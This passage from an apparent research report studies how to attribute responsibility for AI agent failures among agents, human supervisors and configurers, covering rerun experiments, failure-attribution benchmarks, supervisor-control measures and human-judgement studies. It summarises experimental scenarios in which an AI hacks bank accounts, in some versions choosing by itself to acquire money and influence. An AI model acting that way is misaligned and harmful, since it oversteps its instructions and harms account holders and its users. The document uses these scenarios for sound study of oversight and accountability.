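The main experiment covered 47 failed runs of an agent built on the model Qwen3.6-27B. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before a file search and in none of 32 from just after it, because the search had turned it towards the wrong part of the program. But in 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, with no single step accounting for half of the loss. The largest drop usually came early, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit, so an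 investigator who looks only at what the agent changed could easily miss it.

The method takes a lot of computation, about 331 continuations for each run. When Shen and colleagues tested it on simulated data based on their measurements, even the full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. Roughly a quarter of the selected runs could not be replayed exactly. Runs in which an agent sent emails or moved money would be even harder to replay, because restoring the agent's files doesn't undo those actions.

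Reruns also measure something slightly different from the sepsis calculations. They show what the agent tends to do from a given point, with fresh random numbers each time. If the supervisor in the warning example were a program, rerunning it with a warning would give the 70% that the company already knew, but would not show whether a warning would have worked on this occasion.

An investigator can't rerun a human supervisor even for that purpose, because she remembers the invoice and knows how things turned out. The investigator could show the invoice to other supervisors, but this would measure how people in that job behave, not what she would have done. The investigator could also rerun only the agent and keep her decisions as they were, but this repeats the mistake in the bodyguard example if she would have reacted to the agent's new behaviour. The investigator can therefore measure the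 AI's side of a mixed run but has to make assumptions about the human side, and a report should identify which numbers are measured and which depend on assumptions.

Claims that a particular step was fatal are weaker than they sound when nobody has rerun any part of the run. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of errors by coding agents, uses "unrecoverable" to mean that the researchers saw no recovery, not that recovery was impossible.

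### Finding the decisive step in a log

A company with many failures to investigate may prefer the cheaper method of giving each log to a language model and asking which step went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using Who&When, a dataset of 184 failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating AI agents. They define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and they choose the earliest if there are several. Their best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and their best for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time.

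These results mostly come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Several datasets have followed. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in real runs of coding and computer-use agents. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded what each agent was told as well as what it produced. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. *VERSE* (2026) used runs in which the researchers had planted a fault.

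| Source | Step to find | Best exact-step accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When | earliest error whose correction would have brought success | 14.2% |
| Rahman and colleagues | first mistake | 26.8% for coding, 32.3% for computer use, among general-purpose models |
| Chen and colleagues | point at which failure became inevitable | 30.3% from full logs, 33.3% with reruns |
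| Zhang and colleagues, LongRCA Bench | earliest decisive error that nobody repaired | 24.1% |
| *VERSE* | planted fault | 36.9% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the models, logs and run lengths differ. Chen and colleagues' step accuracy was 76% higher, in relative terms, on full logs than on logs that left out the agents' inputs and the system description. A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained for the task did better than the much larger general-purpose models.

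The second column matters more for dividing responsibility. Suppose an agent submits a forged invoice and the supervisor, whose job is to catch forgeries, approves it. Who&When's rule picks the agent's submission, because it came first. Chen and colleagues' rule picks the supervisor's approval, because the money was safe until someone whose job was to check missed the error. If the configurer had told the agent to accept any bank details on an invoice, *LongRCA Bench*'s rule would pick that instruction, since the agent only carried it out. Each rule picks a different party, but in the basic case the outcome depended on all three parties, so choosing one step is a convention, as is choosing a rule for dividing responsibility into shares.

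People also disagree about which step caused a failure. When two annotators for *LongRCA Bench* marked the same log, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and the same role in 66.1%. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have tackled the task. The paper argues that models scored low on earlier tests partly because those tests accepted only one correct answer, and reports that models sampled several times found many of the steps that different experts had chosen. This is a fair defence of the models, but the experts' disagreement makes it harder to decide from the log who should pay.

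Planted faults avoid the disagreement, because the researchers know where the fault is, but they can make the task artificially easy. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failures, which its makers produced by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping those that then failed. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier on two of the systems in that dataset. It read each step's reasoning without seeing any other step, yet found the fault in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of the systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on those logs scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. A vendor's claim of near-perfect accuracy on planted faults should therefore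 carry little weight in a dispute about a real fault.

Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to find the first mistake in the 47 failed runs, then checked the answers against reruns instead of human opinion. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest measured drop in the agent's chances of success. That comparison is a little harsh, since the reruns often can't identify the step reliably either. But the researchers also measured the agent's chances just before and after 95 of the steps the models named, and the chances did not fall at 64 of them. The two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Using a model's answer as the starting point for reruns saved almost nothing.

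In most of these tests, only AI agents can be at fault. *POIROT* (2026) is an exception. Its simulated medical team has seven components that might be at fault, including a parent who presses for more treatment sessions than the protocol allows. Any combination of the seven can be to blame, so the test has 128 possible answers and at least allows for shared responsibility.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide, lets automated systems rank the steps most likely to have been decisive, but requires a named person to decide whenever a finding assigns responsibility within an organisation. This is sensible given the accuracy of current methods. That person should also record the rule used to identify the decisive step, so that a supervisor who is blamed can check whether the agent would have been blamed under another rule.

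## Measuring the supervisor's control across many cases

Correctly identifying the decisive step in one log doesn't show how well the supervisor could prevent losses in general. The careful supervisor catches 95 of every 100 forged invoices and the hurried one catches 5, but each has the same degree of responsibility for one they let through. Telling them apart takes evidence from many invoices, including those where nothing went wrong.

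### How predictable the supervisor is

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much a person adds to an automated system's decisions. If someone who knows the AI's output can always predict what the supervisor will do, she adds nothing of her own. If the output gives no clue, the decision is entirely hers. For cases in between they use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty:

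H(X) = − sum over the possible values of X of [p × log₂ p]

Here p is the probability of each value. A decision that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1, one that goes the same way 90% of the time has 0.47, and one that always goes the same way has 0.

Let X be the supervisor's choice to stop or approve an invoice, and Y the AI's output, an alarm or no alarm. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Then

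human responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Suppose the AI raises an alarm on half the invoices, and the supervisor follows the AI 90% of the time, whether or not there is an alarm. She stops half the invoices, so H(X) = 1. Because she follows the AI 90% of the time, H(X|Y) = 0.47 and her score is 0.47. If she followed it 99% of the time, her score would be 0.08.

The same habit can produce a very different score. If the AI raises an alarm on only 2% of invoices and she still follows the AI nine times in ten, H(X) falls to 0.52 and her score rises to 0.91, because the AI had passed 84% of the invoices she stops. In either case, the rest of the total goes to the automation as a whole, and the measure does not separate the AI component from the configurer who chose its alarm threshold.

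Douer and Meyer predict the score before anyone uses a system by assuming that the person knows how accurate the AI is and combines its output with her own evidence as well as possible. The prediction depends mainly on each party's *sensitivity*, or how well it can tell the two kinds of case apart. When the AI is more than twice as sensitive as the person, her predicted score is below 20%. When they are equally sensitive, her predicted score is 40–60% if both sensitivities are high and 60–80% if both are low, because she has little reason to rely on a poor AI.

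Their model also implies that it can make no difference whether an action needs the person's approval or goes ahead unless she stops it, since she has the same information either way. But the model doesn't account for time, and the difference could be very large for a supervisor who has three seconds per invoice.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on students doing simulated quality control. Each student judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green signal showed an automated system's classification. Forty percent of the items were defective. The researchers controlled the students' sensitivity by varying how much the heights of defective and intact items overlapped.

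In the first experiment, 60 students each made 100 decisions with a good system and 100 with a poor one. The good system flagged 87% of defective items and 13% of intact ones, and the poor one flagged 69% and 31%. In the second experiment, 30 students with low sensitivity used two systems of equal, high sensitivity. One had an alarm threshold that suited the students' payoffs. The other had a much lower threshold, so it flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones. After using each system, students rated their contribution from 1 to 7.

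| Student's sensitivity | System | Predicted score | Measured score | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | good, matching threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | good, much lower threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six rows, predicted scores correlate with measured scores at 0.98, and measured scores correlate with felt contribution at 0.94. These correlations are high, but they compare only six averages, and a correlation can be high even when the predictions are consistently too low. Students with low sensitivity scored 43–46% with a good system when they should have scored 12%, because they overrated their own ability. In the first experiment, these students and the good system had a combined sensitivity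 of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3. The students would have done better to copy the system's signal, which would have given them a score of 0.

The ratings of felt contribution came from questions about how much the students had used and relied on the system. The correlation therefore shows that students knew roughly how far they had followed it, but not whether they felt answerable for the results.

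Douer and Meyer (2022) ran a later test, reported in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, with 60 students in pairs. One student in each pair did the task while the other watched. Once again, the students doing the task took on more responsibility with the poor system than with the good one, as the model predicts. The students watching gave too little weight to the system's abilities when judging their partner's responsibility.

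### Copying, guessing and judging well

A high score does not mean good supervision. Suppose half the invoices in a test batch are forged, and the AI correctly classifies nine in ten of both the forged and the genuine ones. Five supervisors review the batch:

| Supervisor | Forged invoices stopped | Genuine invoices stopped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the AI | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Always does the opposite of what the AI recommends | 10% | 90% | 0 |
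| Follows the AI but slips at random one time in ten | 82% | 18% | 0.47 |
| Is always right | 100% | 0% | 0.47 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The supervisor who is always right gets the same score as the one who errs at random, because both disagree with the AI one time in ten. The supervisor who tosses a coin gets the maximum score without exercising any judgement. The score measures how independent a supervisor's choices are of the AI's output, but she controls losses only if her choices also depend on whether the invoice is forged.

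A supervisor who approves everything has no score. Her choice never varies, so H(X) and H(X|Y) are both 0, and 0 divided by 0 is undefined. If she instead stopped one invoice in a thousand at random, her score would be 1.

The full version of the formula creates another problem because it replaces Y with the automation's inputs as well as its conclusions. If an AI has read every document the supervisor reads, and she applies a consistent rule to them, anyone who knew the AI's inputs and her rule could predict her decision. Her score would be 0 even if her rule were far better than the AI's. Douer and Meyer avoid this in their examples by assuming that the person and the automation observe different, unrelated features of each case, but this assumption will often be false for a modern AI agent.

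A supervisor can also score 0 and still cause a loss. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure to an Israeli dairy, where an operator presses a button to clean a milk container when a sensor shows that it is empty. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and shows that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator then starts the cleaning, detergent ruins the milk.

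The alerts are so reliable that checking them costs more than it saves. Even when the operator suspects that the container still holds milk, it is empty 99.8% of the time. Going to look costs 750 shekels in lost production if the container is empty, or about 748 on average. Cleaning without looking costs 5,040 shekels if there is milk, but only about 11 on average. The operator therefore does best by obeying every alert, which gives a score of 0. Yet if an alert is false and the operator presses the button, pressing it is a but-for cause of the loss, because the milk would otherwise have survived.

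These two findings are consistent because the but-for test compares two actions on one day, while the score describes a pattern across many days. But the score doesn't account for the supervisor's choice of pattern. The operator, who had a good reason to copy the alerts, gets the same 0 as would a supervisor who copies an unreliable agent because she can't be bothered to read invoices.

An investigator can deal with this by comparing error rates with and without the supervisor. In the test batch, the AI alone gets 10% of invoices wrong. The supervisor who is always right removes all of those errors, the one who copies the AI leaves the rate at 10%, and the one who tosses a coin raises it to 50%. This comparison requires knowing which invoices in the batch are forged, but it measures something much closer to control.

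Entropy also can't be calculated from a single event, which is a problem for anyone investigating one loss. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* proposes two measures to use instead. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the action was.

In its example, a system warns of a problem. The warning alone implies a 72% chance of a problem, the person's own observation alone implies 1%, and the best combination of the two implies 8%. The person ignores the warning, but there is a problem. The human share of the information is 79%, because the combined estimate is much closer to the one based on the person's observation than to the one based on the warning. Ignoring the warning is still 100% reasonable, because it had the higher expected value.

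Giving both numbers is useful, since 79% alone could look like a measure of fault. But the 79% describes how an ideal reasoner would have weighed the evidence, not how this person did. The second number also depends on the units, because it equals e^(chosen action's value − best action's value). An action worth 10p less than the best one is 90% reasonable if the investigator measures value in pounds, but less than 0.01% reasonable if they measure it in pence.

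### How often a party is decisive

The *Banzhaf index*, the measure of voting power that Braham and van Hees generalised, treats control as the ability to decide an outcome. The investigator lists every combination of choices the other parties could make and counts those in which this party's choice would settle the result. With n parties, each of whom can act or not act,

Banzhaf index = number of combinations in which the party is decisive / 2^(n − 1)

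In the basic case, the supervisor is decisive in only one of the four combinations of the other two parties' choices, the one where both act. The supervisor therefore gets 1/4, as do the configurer and the agent. In the two-approver case, the agent is decisive only if the clerk doesn't sign, so the agent and the clerk each get 1/2. With ten copies of the agent, the configurer gets 1023/1024 and each copy gets 1/1024. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices for explaining AI systems, notes that the values don't generally add up to the total. In the basic case they add up to 3/4, so they are not shares.

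The index also shows why formal weight is a poor guide to power, a point that *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) traces back to Shapley and Shubik in 1954. Suppose a payment needs 51 points of approval, and the agent has 50 points, a clerk 49 and a manager 1. The clerk has 48 more points than the manager, but both have an index of 1/4, because each is decisive only when the agent approves and the other doesn't.

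Counting every combination equally amounts to assuming that each of the other parties chooses independently between two options with equal odds. If the company adds a second supervisor who must also approve each payment, the first supervisor's index falls from 1/4 to 1/8, although she can still stop every payment that reaches her.

Using actual frequencies gives a more sensible answer. Suppose the agent submits 20 of every 100 forgeries, so the first supervisor's choice decides the outcome for 20. If a second supervisor independently lets 95% of forgeries through, the first supervisor's choice still decides the outcome for 19. If the second lets only 5% through, the first supervisor's choice decides it for one. Adding a supervisor who approves almost everything therefore barely reduces the first supervisor's control, although it reduces everyone else's Shapley share as much as adding a careful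 supervisor would.

But a supervisor's choice can determine the outcome even when she doesn't know which option is right. If she cannot tell a forged invoice from a genuine one, her choice still determines whether the company loses its money, but she has no way to choose well.

### What a party could have guaranteed

Knowledge enters the calculation in the work of Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*. They represent a situation as a game in which players move in turn, and a player who cannot tell two positions apart must choose in the same way in both. They define three kinds of responsibility for an outcome:

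- *Forward:* before the game starts, a group has a joint strategy that guarantees avoiding the outcome, whatever the others do.
- *Strategic backward:* at some point in the game as actually played, the group could have guaranteed avoiding the outcome from then on, given what it knew.
- *Causal backward:* the group would have avoided the outcome by following a different strategy, given the strategies the others actually had.

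In each case, no smaller group within it may meet the condition. The Shapley value then turns the results into numbers for individual players.

Suppose the configurer decides whether the supervisor's screen will compare an invoice's bank details with the company's records, a check that always exposes a forgery. The supervisor then approves or stops the invoice. The outcome to avoid is a wrong decision, either paying a forged invoice or refusing a genuine one.

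If the configurer provides the comparison and the supervisor still decides wrongly, her strategic responsibility is 1 and the configurer's is 0, because she could have guaranteed the right decision by using the comparison. If the configurer leaves it out and she guesses wrongly, each gets 1/2, because they could have guaranteed the right decision together but not alone. This seems right, and neither the Banzhaf index nor the entropy measure gives the same result.

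The result changes if the outcome to avoid is only the loss of money. The supervisor could have guaranteed that no money was lost by stopping every invoice, so her strategic responsibility is 1 even without the comparison. But stopping every invoice would also leave genuine suppliers unpaid, and an investigator who ignores this will find that anyone with a stop button had full control.

Strategic responsibility can also fall on whoever acts last. In one of Baier and colleagues' examples, four bystanders arrive one after another at an accident with three victims, and each can help one. The first and third help, the second and fourth don't, and a victim dies. The fourth gets a strategic responsibility of 1 and the second gets 0, because only the fourth knew that her help would decide whether all three victims survived. A supervisor at the end of a chain of approvals could easily be in the fourth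 bystander's position.

Requiring a guarantee is too strict for most supervision. Neither a supervisor who catches 95% of forgeries nor one who catches 5% can guarantee a right decision, so the definitions treat them alike. To measure a supervisor's control, an investigator needs to know at least her probability of catching a forgery. Some later work, including *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), attributes responsibility in a probabilistic setting.

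### Vetoes that nobody uses

Suppose a supervisor has approved all 10,000 invoices in the log. She may have read them all and found nothing wrong, or she may have read none of them. The entropy measure gives no score, and the Banzhaf index depends only on the payment rules, so neither distinguishes these two cases.

The company could find out by planting forged invoices in her queue. A supervisor who catches 95% of forgeries would miss three planted ones in a row only about once in 8,000 tries. If she misses all three, her approval is very likely a formality, and the company can't count her as an effective safeguard. She can still stop payments, though, so the company can't say that she was unable to intervene.

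An unused veto can also affect outcomes by changing what others do. A configurer who expects the supervisor to read every invoice may give the agent stricter instructions, so that few forgeries reach her. The investigator can detect this effect only by removing the veto before the others choose their policies, so that they can adapt.

### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. According to Douer and Meyer, a person's duties can exceed her influence because she lacks the authority to act, because the system is too opaque for her to use her authority well, or because chance leaves her actions with little effect on the outcome.

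The dairy operator may be an example. Douer and colleagues asked five people at the dairy about a false alert that had led the operator to ruin 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the person who pressed the button bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that person fully responsible, and the chief financial officer, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings. The researchers describe the ratings as anecdotal, though *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports a similar pattern among the public.

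The managers had a point, however, because in the scenario the shift supervisor had filled the container only half an hour earlier, and milk normally lasts about four hours. The shift supervisor said the operator should have called to ask. The operator's score of 0 is based on the assumption that checking requires a 15-minute trip to the container, but a phone call might have been much quicker. If so, obeying every alert was not clearly the best policy.

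Comparing the predicted score with the measured one can help distinguish a crumple zone from a negligent supervisor. If the best possible supervisor in that post would score close to 0, the company has given someone a duty without much ability to affect the results. If the best possible supervisor would score 80% and the actual one scores 0, she has useful information and isn't using it. The prediction has to allow for the time she had, which Douer and Meyer's model doesn't. Otherwise a company could give her three seconds per invoice and blame her for not using information she had no time to read.

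### Control over the goal and control over the means

Control can also depend on how many circumstances an action would work in. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues, 2020) tests an idea that the philosopher James Woodward, a co-author, helped to develop. An action is a *robust* cause of an outcome if the outcome would still have followed under many changes to the background circumstances. The paper's contrasting example is a nineteenth-century case in which a lit match set fire to a cask of rum, the fire burned a ship, and an insurance executive ruined by the loss killed himself. The match was a fragile cause of his death, because a small change at any stage could have prevented the death.

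Two causes can raise the probability of an outcome equally but differ in robustness. Suppose that 20% of patients recover without treatment, and that each patient is equally likely to have either of two background conditions. With one drug, 60% of patients recover in each condition. With another, everyone recovers in the first condition but only 20% in the second, the same as without treatment. Both drugs raise the overall recovery rate to 60%, but the first is more robust because it helps in both conditions.

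In the first experiment, 102 people watched a player throw a dart that determined whether a computer would roll one, two or three dice. The player won if the dice totalled at least 6, which happens with 1 of the 6 rolls of one die, 26 of the 36 rolls of two dice and 206 of the 216 rolls of three. Later experiments varied how robustly the throw caused the win while keeping the probability of winning fixed. People held the player more responsible when the throw was a more robust cause of the win, but they didn't judge the throw to be a stronger cause.

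A capable AI agent could make its configurer's choice of goal a robust cause in this sense. Suppose the configurer tells an agent to get a supplier paid, and the possible routes are a bank transfer, a company card and a request to a clerk. Each route may be open or closed, which gives eight combinations. An agent that can use only bank transfers succeeds in four of them. An agent that tries every route succeeds in seven, so the configurer has more control over whether the supplier gets paid by choosing that goal.

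A supervisor who can block only bank transfers has less control when the agent is more capable. Blocking the transfer always stops the simple agent's payment, but it stops the capable agent's payment only if the other two routes are also closed, which is true in one of the four combinations of those routes being open or closed. To keep her control as agents become more capable, she needs a veto over the payment by any route.

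The agent gains control over how to reach the goal. If several methods would work, its choice determines which records the company keeps and whether the company can recover the money later. A configurer who specified only the goal may have been unable to predict that choice.

Whether the configurer's goal is a robust cause of a *loss* therefore depends on the goal. If it was to empty the inbox by five o'clock, blocking one way of paying the forged invoice would not have saved the £900, because a capable agent would have found another. If the goal was to pay only genuine suppliers, the loss also required the forgery to fool the agent, so a small change to the invoice might have prevented it.

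The result of counting circumstances depends on how the investigator divides them, which is a familiar weakness of the method. If the investigator splits the clerk route into three clerks who could each be asked separately, there are 32 combinations and the capable agent succeeds in 31, although nothing about the company has changed. The investigator should therefore list the routes the agent could actually have used and estimate how often each was open, instead of counting every combination equally.

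## Comparing the calculations with people's judgements

Researchers often test a definition of causation by comparing its results with intuition. Halpern and Beckers both revised definitions that gave counterintuitive results in particular stories. A proposed split of responsibility for an AI accident will face the same kind of check.

A few researchers' reactions to a few stories are weak evidence for a definition of causation. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, accept a criticism by Glymour and others that such definitions rest on intuitions about a very small fraction of possible causal structures. Experiments at least replace those reactions with ratings from many people. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, point out that legal decisions about causation often rest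 on common sense, so the ratings may also help predict what a jury would do. The ratings can't show on their own that a split of responsibility is correct, because a formula could match them by reproducing people's mistakes.

### Team games

The degree of responsibility makes precise predictions about teams. In one of the experiments that Lagnado and colleagues review, four players each estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure. The team won under one rule if at least one player was exactly right, and under another only if everyone was within 2 of the correct number. Participants then rated each player's responsibility for the result. In overdetermined cases the ratings fell as k rose, and the degree explained them better than the but-for test. But participants also blamed players more for larger errors, even when the extra error didn't affect the result.

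The ratings might fall only because people divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, tested this with a team that wins only if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does. Suppose A and two others fail. If C is the one who succeeds, only D has to change before A's failure decides the result, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If B is the one who succeeds, all three other players have to change, so it is 1/4. Participants blamed A more when C had succeeded, although three players had failed in both cases.

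When all four failed, participants blamed C more than A. The degree of responsibility doesn't explain this difference, because it is 1/3 for both. But C's failure could have become decisive in two ways (if D and A had succeeded, or D and B), and A's in only one. This supports counting the ways an event could have been decisive, at least as a description of how people judge.

Lagnado and colleagues asked 40 people how critical player A was to various team challenges, and how responsible A was once the results were known. A simple rule predicted the judgements of criticality almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97). It gives a player 1 if the team can't win without them, and 1/m if any one of m players could do the same job. The Banzhaf index, which is the probability that A would be decisive if the others were equally likely to succeed or fail, matched these judgements much less closely (0.62).

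| Predictor | Correlation with responsibility ratings |
|---|---|
| How critical A was beforehand (simple rule) | 0.67 |
| But-for test | 0.74 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.77 |
| But-for test and how critical A was | 0.89 |
| Degree of responsibility and how critical A was | 0.90 |

The degree of responsibility predicts people's judgements only slightly better than the but-for test, partly because the two made very similar predictions for the chosen challenges. Adding how critical the player was improves the predictions much more. But this may not be an independent factor, since Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023) argue in *Making a positive difference* that judging how critical someone is already involves thinking about responsibility.

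When the rules of the challenge stayed the same, ratings rose with the degree, from 48 to 58 to 82 as the number of changes needed fell from two to one to none. Across different rules, a lower degree could receive a higher rating. For example, if all four players fail when one success would have been enough to win, each failure was decisive and A's degree is 1. If all four had to succeed, A's degree is only 1/4, yet participants held A more responsible.

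In the invoice example, four failures when any one success would have prevented the loss are like four supervisors who each miss a forgery that any of them could have stopped. Four failures that were each enough to cause the loss are like four approvers who each sign off on a payment that needed only one signature. The degree of responsibility is higher for the supervisors, but the ratings suggest that people would judge the approvers more harshly. People seem to care whether a failure was enough to cause the loss, which is the half of Sartorio's puzzle that the degree leaves out.

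Like the calculated degrees of responsibility, participants' ratings are not shares of a whole. Participants rated situations on separate scales, and Lagnado and colleagues conclude that people will hold several parties fully responsible for the same result.

### Usual and unusual actions

A party's degree of responsibility does not depend on how often it has done the same thing before, but people's judgements can. In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado (2018) showed 453 people animations about two drivers, Tom and Ben, who use the two central parking spaces in a town where a delivery truck comes on Fridays. In one version the truck needs only one space, so both cars must be there to block it. In the other it needs both spaces, so either car is enough to block it. Tom parks there every day, and Ben either does the same or parks there only on the Friday. That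 Friday, both cars are present and the truck can't deliver.

When both cars were needed, each driver has a degree of 1. If a sign had warned about the truck, participants rated occasional Ben as more of a cause than regular Tom (6.07 against 4.86 out of 10). Without the sign there was no reliable difference. When either car was enough, each driver has a degree of 1/2, and participants rated Tom higher than Ben (6.66 against 6.16). That gap is small, and among participants who saw the sign it fell just short of statistical significance. Ratings were also higher overall when either car was enough (6.5 against 5.3), the opposite of what the degree predicts.

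Icard, Kominsky and Knobe have a formula that predicts the reversal:

causal strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

Here p is how often the party acts, necessity is 1 if the outcome depended on the act and 0 if it didn't, and sufficiency is the chance that the act would have been enough under varying conditions. Tom parks on all five days (p = 1) and Ben on one (p = 0.2).

- Both cars needed: Ben scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, and Tom scores 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.
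- Either car enough: Ben scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and Tom scores 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.

The directions are right, but the formula ignores the sign. (Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ranking handles only the version where both cars were needed. When either is enough, the test for each driver uses the same imagined world, with both spaces empty, so the ranking can't separate them.)

Beckers explains the reversal by what each driver could expect. If both cars are needed, Ben knows that Tom will be there, so Ben's parking raises the chance that the truck is blocked from 0 to 1. Tom expects Ben only one day in five, so Tom's parking raises it from 0 to 0.2. If either car is enough, Ben's parking adds nothing, while Tom's raises the chance from 0.2 to 1. This would also explain why the difference disappeared when both cars were needed and nobody had warned the drivers. *I know what you did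 last summer (and how often)* likewise argues that frequency affects causal judgements by changing what people think the agents knew. Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, replicated and extended twelve studies of norm violations and still describe the explanation as debated.

If expectations are the explanation, people include them in their answers even when asked only about causation. An investigator who asks a panel how far a supervisor "caused" a loss may therefore be getting a judgement of how much the supervisor is to blame.

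In a second experiment, with 735 people, the truck could come on any day, and how often each driver parked there no longer had a reliable effect on people's judgements. Forged invoices can also arrive on any day, so the effect may be weak in the cases this report considers.

### A user, an AI agent and a hacked bank

Carro and Lagnado used a story closer to the invoice case. A man asks a general-purpose AI to "generate money quickly", and it does so by hacking hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. Participants in the UK and US rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the loss. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution, in effect applying a but-for test themselves.

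The first study had 50 participants, who gave the AI 80.4 for causation and the user 42.2. The second had about 160 participants and added two versions of the scenario. In one, the user tells the AI to hack the bank. In the other, he only mentions wanting money for a political campaign, and the AI decides for itself to acquire money and influence. A third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the man did the hacking.

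| Story | Human as cause | AI as cause | Loss likely without the human | Loss likely without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 24 | 22 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 41 | 19 |
| AI chooses the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 48 | 29 |
| AI tells human to hack the bank | 84 | 56 | 29 | 31 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 23 | 46 |

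The formal answer is the same in every row. With U for what the user says, A for the hacking and L for the loss, the chain is

- A = U
- L = A

Setting either U or A to 0 prevents the loss, so each party is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of one half. Swapping the human and the AI does not change these values.

The top row is the most informative. Participants thought that removing the user or the AI would have made about the same difference, in line with the but-for test, yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause, so something other than making a difference must explain the gap. When the AI chose to hack, participants thought the loss fairly likely even without this particular user. Perhaps they assumed that someone else would have made a similar request, since millions of people use the AI in the story. Part of the gap in that row may therefore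 come from a different causal model rather than a different idea of what a cause is.

Carro and Lagnado explain the results mainly by autonomy. In their view, an AI that carries out an order looks like a mechanism passing on the user's choice, while one that picks its own means looks like the source of the harm. They contrast this with earlier work by Cheung and others, where both parties were human and the one who carried out the order was usually rated as more of a cause. Kenton and colleagues' criterion would similarly distinguish an agent with exact instructions from one with only a goal. But when the AI chose the goal as well as the means, its rating stayed the same, so more autonomy doesn't always mean a higher rating. Intention fits the results at least as well, because whenever only one party meant to hack the bank, that party was rated higher, and when both did, the human was.

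When the roles were swapped, the human scored higher than the AI for the same action. For giving the order to hack, the human scored 82 and the AI 56. For choosing to hack after a vague request, the human scored 93 and the AI 80. The symmetry condition behind the Shapley value rules out differences based only on the kind of agent.

Two more studies added parties to the story. In one, the company that developed the AI either ignored test results showing that the AI could attack banks or failed to test it properly. In the other, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out.

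| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack, developer ignored its tests | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| User asks for money, developer didn't test properly | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| User orders the hack, AI in two parts | 89 | model 52, tool 57 | not in the story |
| User asks for money, AI in two parts | 25 | model 69, tool 78 | not in the story |

If proper action by the developer would have prevented the loss, the developer is another but-for cause. All three parties then have a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley shares of the user and the AI both fall from a half to a third. People's ratings matched neither calculation. Carro and Lagnado report that adding the developer lowered the user's rating from 51 to 38 when he had only asked for money, but left the AI's roughly unchanged. The user's drop may not be due only to the developer, because the story that produced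 the 51 mentioned his political campaign and the one with the developer didn't. In the first study, which also left out the campaign, he got 42 with no developer in the story.

When the user ordered the hack, once participants knew about the developer, they thought the loss would have been quite likely even without the user (59, up from 24), but they still rated him the biggest cause. They apparently thought someone could be replaceable and still be the main cause.

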